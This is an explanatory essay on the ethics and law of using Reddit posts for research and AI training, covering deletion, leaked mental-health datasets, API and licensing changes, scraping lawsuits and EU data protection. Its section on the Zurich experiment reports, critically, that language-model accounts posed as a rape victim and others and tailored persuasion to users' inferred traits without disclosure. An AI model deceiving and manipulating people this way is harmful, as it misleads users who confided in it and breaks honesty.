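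Excluding posts deleted "prior to archiving" still leaves in many that their writers deleted later. If an archive copies a post within an hour and the writer deletes it that evening, the post stays in the corpus. If nobody checks again, nearly half of the r/Advice posts in such an archive may be ones their writers have since deleted. Reagle recommends using only messages that have had time to be deleted. On the three advice forums he watched, few writers were still deleting posts after about 40 days. A researcher who waits that long, or looks up each post again before the analysis, will miss only the late deletions.

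Developers of language models have a harder problem, because they can't easily remove a post from a model already trained on it. They can leave it out of the next training set, but only if they find out that the writer deleted it.

Sharing posts' identification numbers instead of their text, as Berkane and colleagues did, lets other researchers retrieve only what is still on Reddit. Fiesler recommended this in 2019. However, nobody can repeat the study exactly once some posts are gone. Sharing only the numbers also protects deleted posts only if everyone retrieves the text from Reddit, because archives such as Arctic Shift, where Berkane's team got the posts, may still hold the deleted text under the same number.

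Access agreements are the usual protection for the most sensitive data. The organisers of eRisk and CLPsych give their collections to researchers who accept conditions on their use. But Rehman, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Text-Based Depression and Suicide Risk Prediction from Social Media*, say they took both collections from Kaggle, where anyone can upload a dataset, and describe the files as mirrors of the originals.

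The evidence that restricted data leaked is weaker than it sounds. The paper's link for CLPsych leads to a dataset named for "cognitive distortion", a term for habitual errors in thinking, so the data's origin is unclear. The paper describes eRisk as a collection of long user histories, but the median user in its version has only 10 posts. The files may be extracts, altered copies or something else.

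If the datasets are genuine copies, one person's upload removed the agreement's protection for everyone whose posts are in the file. If they aren't, the researchers trained a suicide classifier on posts whose source and labels they had not established. The researchers say they followed the datasets' terms and removed personal identifiers. But the paper prints seven sample posts in quotation marks, two of them labelled as suicidal ideation, and a reader could type these into a search engine to look for the originals.

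Asking moderators for permission takes less work than asking every user. For *It's Always a Losing Game*, researchers asked moderators if they could advertise for interviewees and promised to share their findings, and several moderators were interested. Moderators know which questions will upset people and can announce a study in advance. But they are volunteers whom the members usually did not elect, and they can't consent on behalf of thousands of strangers.

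When the moderators of r/schizophrenia learned of the paper about their forum, they polled the members, who chose to keep the rule that moderators approve research. The moderators also created a flair that let users opt out of data collection, and removed it when nobody used it. Retraction Watch does not report why nobody did. Members may have been content to leave the decision to the moderators, or may have missed the option. Some may also have disliked a visible tag that marked them as unwilling.

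### The Zurich experiment

These safeguards all concern text that people had already written. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich went further and took part in the conversation. They chose r/changemyview, where users post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Over several months, the researchers used accounts run by language models to post more than 1,700 comments there, while users thought they were arguing with people.

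Some of the accounts posed as people whose identities gave their arguments weight, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, one language model guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and another model used those guesses to tailor the argument. The subreddit's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told users in April 2025.

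The Zurich team argued that the public needed to know how persuasive AI could be, that people would have behaved differently if they had known, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm before it was posted. The point about behaviour is sound, and ethics boards do sometimes allow deception. But researchers can recruit volunteers, tell them that a study may involve deception, and explain everything afterwards, which is closer to what Cheng and colleagues did when they tested the effects of flattering replies. The Zurich team left the explanation to the moderators. In 2020, Zellers and colleagues had refused even to post machine-written advice on Reddit, because somebody might follow it.

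The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It declined at first to stop publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said it would review such studies more strictly.

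Reddit banned the accounts. Ben Lee, its chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was sending the university formal legal demands. Other researchers were angry too. Responding in *Research Ethics* to a report by the news site 404 Media, Greenhalgh called the experiment "a terrible breach of research ethics".

The experiment involved human subjects by the American definition, because the researchers interacted with people and tried to change their minds. Yet the one review beforehand produced only advice, which the team was free to ignore. Users who had confided in the supposed rape victim could learn the truth only if they saw the moderators' announcement.

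## What do Reddit's rules and the law allow?

Until 2023, researchers seldom had to think about permission. Reddit's API was free, and anyone could search or download most of the site through Pushshift. In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users, because AI companies were training models on its text without paying. From July, it charged them $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Reddit cut off Pushshift in May and later restored access only for moderators. Thousands of subreddits closed in protest. According to Fast Company Middle East, Reddit had given little thought to the volunteer moderators and independent researchers who used these tools every day.

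*Reddit blackout announcements*, a dataset about the protest, came with a note that researchers could no longer collect such data without outside funding. That was probably too pessimistic, since non-commercial use stayed free at up to 100 requests a minute. At up to 100 posts per request, a researcher could in principle take less than a day to collect as many posts as the MindSET dataset contains. Researchers are more limited by which posts they can request. NetLab UFRJ found that the API has no filter for dates, language or location. Oh, Vrakas and colleagues (2025) add in *PETLP*, a guide to the law on social media research, that the API rules out studies reaching back more than about six months. Researchers had previously been able to get older posts from Pushshift.

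The change also affected data that researchers already had. SMHD's creators confirmed to the MindSET team (Mankarious and colleagues) that they could no longer share their dataset, so the team could compare its classifiers only with published scores.

Instead, they used Arctic Shift, an archive built by the developer Arthur Heitmann, and they describe its searchable API as fully compliant with Reddit's privacy policies. That is doubtful, because Reddit's user agreement forbids third parties to redistribute its content without permission. Oh and colleagues think the old Pushshift files, which now circulate as torrents, may also break European database and data protection law.

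### Who owns a post

The woman who wrote about the electricity bill still owns her post, because Reddit's user agreement lets posters keep "any ownership rights you have in Your content" (Techdirt, *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet*, 2025). But she has given Reddit a permanent, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to other companies, and the agreement lists AI training among the permitted uses. The licence is non-exclusive, so she could sell the same story to a magazine, but she can't stop Reddit from selling access to her post.

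Her copyright gives her little power over anyone else who copies the post. Under American law she must register it before she can sue, and hardly anyone registers a forum post. She would also have to overcome fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts are still working out how it applies to AI training. A federal appeals court recently ruled against a defunct legal research startup that had copied Westlaw's material, and lawyers expect the court's reasoning to come up in other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

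### What academics may do

Reddit's developer terms allow academic research if it is non-commercial, credits Reddit and anonymises published results. The version quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes bars researchers from redistributing the data or anything derived from it, including models trained on it. Under that version, a university team could publish the scores of its depression classifier but not the classifier. Other teams couldn't test it on patients, though the schizophrenia experiment by Ernala and colleagues suggests that this is the test such classifiers most need.

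Access has also become harder to get. According to Molehill, a developer's blog, newcomers had to apply for API credentials from November 2025, stating their purpose, the subreddits involved and the expected number of requests. That route closed to newcomers in October 2026.

The intended replacement for academics is Reddit for Researchers, which Reddit is building with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without handing over copies. *OpenMined's Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing* reports that dozens of researchers have joined, with projects on health information, recruitment for clinical trials and the detection of AI-written text. *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (Snurb, 2025) reports that the researcher Ari Stillman complained at a conference in October 2025 that the promised programme had not materialised. Both accounts could be fair,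 because a few dozen places are not many when a single review of mental health research, by Bleuze and colleagues, included about 70 studies that used Reddit.

In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Reddit to ask about its policies. She hoped that platforms and researchers could agree on access that protects users' privacy.

These are the main ways to get the text:

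| Route | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | Holders of existing credentials | Closes in March 2027 |
| Reddit for Researchers | Academics whom Reddit accepts | Few places so far |
| Commercial licence | Companies that negotiate one | Price and contract terms |
| Arctic Shift and old Pushshift files | Anyone who downloads them | No permission from Reddit |

### What Google and OpenAI bought

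Before going public in 2024, Reddit told investors in a filing that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. It expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. The filing did not name the buyers, but Reuters reported that Google was paying $60 million a year, according to 404 Media. OpenAI signed an agreement that May for the roughly $70 million a year mentioned earlier.

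Reddit doesn't share this money with the people who wrote the posts. It pays some popular contributors for awards they receive from other users, but not for training data. If Reddit split all $130 million equally among its 25 billion posts and comments, each would earn about half a cent a year.

Reddit appears to offer no setting that keeps a public post out of its data licences, so the poster's only practical remedy is to delete it. Reddit's policy of May 2024 bars licensees from using deleted posts and comments and from passing content to law enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). Licensees also agree not to build a rival to Reddit, identify users for background checks, or train AI that generates spam, as Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) reports. These promises are useful, but only Reddit can enforce them, and outsiders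 can't check whether a company has removed a deleted post from its training data.

### Reddit against Anthropic

Reddit has sued companies that it accuses of taking text from the site without a licence. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in a California state court. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots copied posts to train Claude, and that they visited the site over 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them.

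Reddit did not sue for copyright infringement, presumably because users own most of the posts. It made five claims under state law:

- breach of contract, meaning the user agreement
- unjust enrichment
- trespass to chattels, which here means interference with Reddit's servers
- interference with Reddit's contracts with its users
- unfair competition

Anthropic moved the case to federal court, where it argued that the dispute was really about copying and that federal copyright law therefore displaced the state claims. This matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies defend themselves against book authors, is a defence to a copyright claim but not to a breach of contract.

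Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court in March 2026. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) describes her two-part test. Copyright law displaces a state claim if the material is the kind of work that copyright covers and the state right is equivalent to a right under copyright. She found that Reddit's posts are that kind of work, but that each of Reddit's claims also involved something other than copying, such as broken access rules or false statements by Anthropic. For the interference claim, this was Reddit's duty to protect its users' privacy, according to *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

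Thompson decided only which court should hear the case, on the basis of Reddit's allegations, although parts of her order read as if Reddit had already won. She wrote, for example, that the user agreement binds Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyer called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain". By late September 2026 Anthropic had not yet had to answer the claims on their merits.

Much will depend on whether a company accepts a website's terms by sending a bot to the site. Courts generally enforce such terms only if the visitor had adequate notice of them. If Reddit wins on this point, its terms could also bind a doctoral student who writes a scraper.

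### Reddit against Perplexity and SerpApi

In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search engine, and three companies that supply scraped data or the means to collect it: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. It accused the suppliers of taking its posts from the extracts shown in Google's search results. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), they accessed almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. As a test, Reddit published a post that only Google's search engine could collect, and within hours Perplexity was giving users its contents.

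The suit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. The measure here is Google's SearchGuard, which uses puzzles and other checks to tell people from bots.

SerpApi (2026) argued that Reddit had no standing to sue over text that belongs to its users. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued that Reddit had not accused it of scraping anything, and that it could not be liable merely for buying scraped data at the end of a "daisy chain".

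Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York rejected most of these arguments in a ruling that MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) sets out his reasons. Reddit owns tens of thousands of posts and comments that it wrote itself, and the DMCA lets "any person injured" sue, not only copyright owners. SearchGuard can count as an access control even though people can read the same pages freely. Engelmayer compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors. He also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself bypassed the system, because it ran the searches through SerpApi's tool.

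Engelmayer also accepted that the defendants might have harmed Reddit's reputation by making its deletion feature easier to bypass. He reasoned that people discuss addiction, fertility or trauma openly in part because they can delete their posts. If a scraper has copied a post from Google, the user can still delete the original, but Reddit has no contract requiring the scraper to delete its copy.

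He dismissed a claim that SerpApi had sold technology for evading copy protection, because SearchGuard controls access to the text, not what people do with it afterwards. He also held that copyright law displaced the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, while Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion about similar claims in California. The rulings differ partly because Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited Reddit's own site, whereas the scrapers had visited Google's.

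The ruling only allows the case to proceed, and Reddit still has to prove its allegations. Perplexity has since dropped its plan to use the law firm Proskauer Rose after Reddit objected that the firm had once worked for Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

Google also sued SerpApi over the same SearchGuard system, but a California judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 because Google had not plausibly alleged that the copyright owners had authorised the system. On 9 November she dismissed what remained of it (Novaknown, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*, 2026). Reddit did better because it could describe each step of the authorisation. Users license their posts to Reddit, and Reddit's contract with Google requires Google to protect those posts from unauthorised access.

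In *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, another New York judge ruled in December 2025 that a company doesn't break the DMCA merely by ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that bots are asked not to visit (Sookman, 2025). Together, the New York rulings suggest that ignoring a written request is not circumvention, but disguising a bot to get past a check may be.

### The threat to the open web

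Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, thinks Reddit's suit endangers search engines, archives and the wider web. Reddit's users own the text at issue, and the defendants took it from Google's site. Perplexity's answers also link back to the threads, much as search results do. He sees the suit as an attempt to charge for access to pages that anyone can read. Writing about Google's case in *Serpapi stories*, he added that barriers aimed at AI companies also block everyone else.

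Researchers have good reason to share this worry. The DMCA lets a court award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. A student whose disguised scraper got past a bot check 10,000 times could in theory owe at least $2 million, a risk few ethics boards or supervisors would allow. However, a court must waive the damages if a university shows it had no reason to know that it was breaking the law.

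Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, calls the trade in scraped posts "data laundering", according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. Reddit has an obvious commercial interest, but posters are also harmed when scrapers ignore the deletion rules that licensees accept. A court could protect posters more directly by enforcing deletion than by letting Reddit decide who may scrape public pages.

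### Copying for research in Europe

European law gives universities more freedom to copy than Reddit's terms do. A 2019 EU directive lets research organisations copy material for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access to it, and a website's contract can't override this right. In 2024, a Hamburg court applied this right to LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a huge dataset of links to images.

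Companies have a weaker right to copy than universities do, because a website can withdraw companies' right with a machine-readable notice. Reddit uses its robots.txt file to disallow all unapproved bots across the entire site. A German university may therefore be able to copy r/depression despite the user agreement, while a German start-up may not. Oh and colleagues warn that the law is much less clear about distributing a model trained on the copies.

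### Health disclosures and data protection

Someone with permission to copy posts may still not be allowed to process the personal information in them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, even indirectly, including information in public posts. Oh and colleagues conclude that removing usernames seldom makes social media data anonymous in the legal sense. Outside the EU, the GDPR applies to organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so Oh and colleagues slightly overstate its reach when they say it applies to Europeans' data wherever the researcher works. Reading years of somebody's posts for signs of depression probably counts as monitoring.

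Article 9 of the GDPR treats health information as a special category of data, which nobody may process unless a specific exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which Reddit researchers almost never have. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exception applies only if users have clearly chosen to make the information available to an unlimited number of people.

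A man who writes "I was diagnosed with bipolar disorder" on an open subreddit has a weak case that he kept it private, since anyone can read it without an account. He might reply that he was writing to a support group from a throwaway account. But even if the exception covers his statement, it doesn't cover everything that researchers do with it:

- A detector infers illness from posts about cooking or football. Somebody who has never mentioned depression has not made it public, and the Court of Justice has held that information from which others can infer a protected fact gets the same protection.
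- Posters often describe other people's health. A woman who writes about her sister's anorexia can't make it public on her sister's behalf.

Most university projects would be safer relying on the exception for scientific research, which requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as restricted access. Researchers also need a general legal ground, usually the public interest for a university and "legitimate interests" for a company. Oh and colleagues consider a written assessment of the privacy risks effectively mandatory. Researchers may collect only what the project needs, so a team can't download a whole subreddit just in case some of it is useful. They must normally tell people that they hold data about them, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

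### Erasure after training

Europeans can ask an organisation to erase their data, but researchers may refuse if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. If a Dutch woman asked a university to remove her from a depression dataset of 10,000 people, the team could hardly argue that losing her data would seriously impair the study. Deleting her posts would take minutes, and retraining a classifier based on word counts would take little longer.

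Training a new large language model, however, can cost many millions of dollars. Regulators have disagreed about whether such a model contains any personal data to erase. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people can demand changes to its output but not to the model itself. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took the stricter view that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting somebody's personal data from it is insignificant. It also said that regulators could order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model. A 2021 settlement with American regulators had already required the app company Everalbum to delete models it had built with its users' photographs.

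A developer who wants to avoid retraining can block answers about a particular person, but the information may remain in the weights. The developer can also try "unlearning", further training intended to remove the effect of certain data. Unlearning is hard to verify because a model that no longer repeats a post in response to one prompt may still do so in response to another.

Erasure is also harder for people who post under pseudonyms, because an organisation that can't tell whose data it holds doesn't have to grant a request unless the person supplies enough information to identify their data. The Dutch woman would have to show that the throwaway account was hers, and if she has already deleted it, she can't prove this by logging in.
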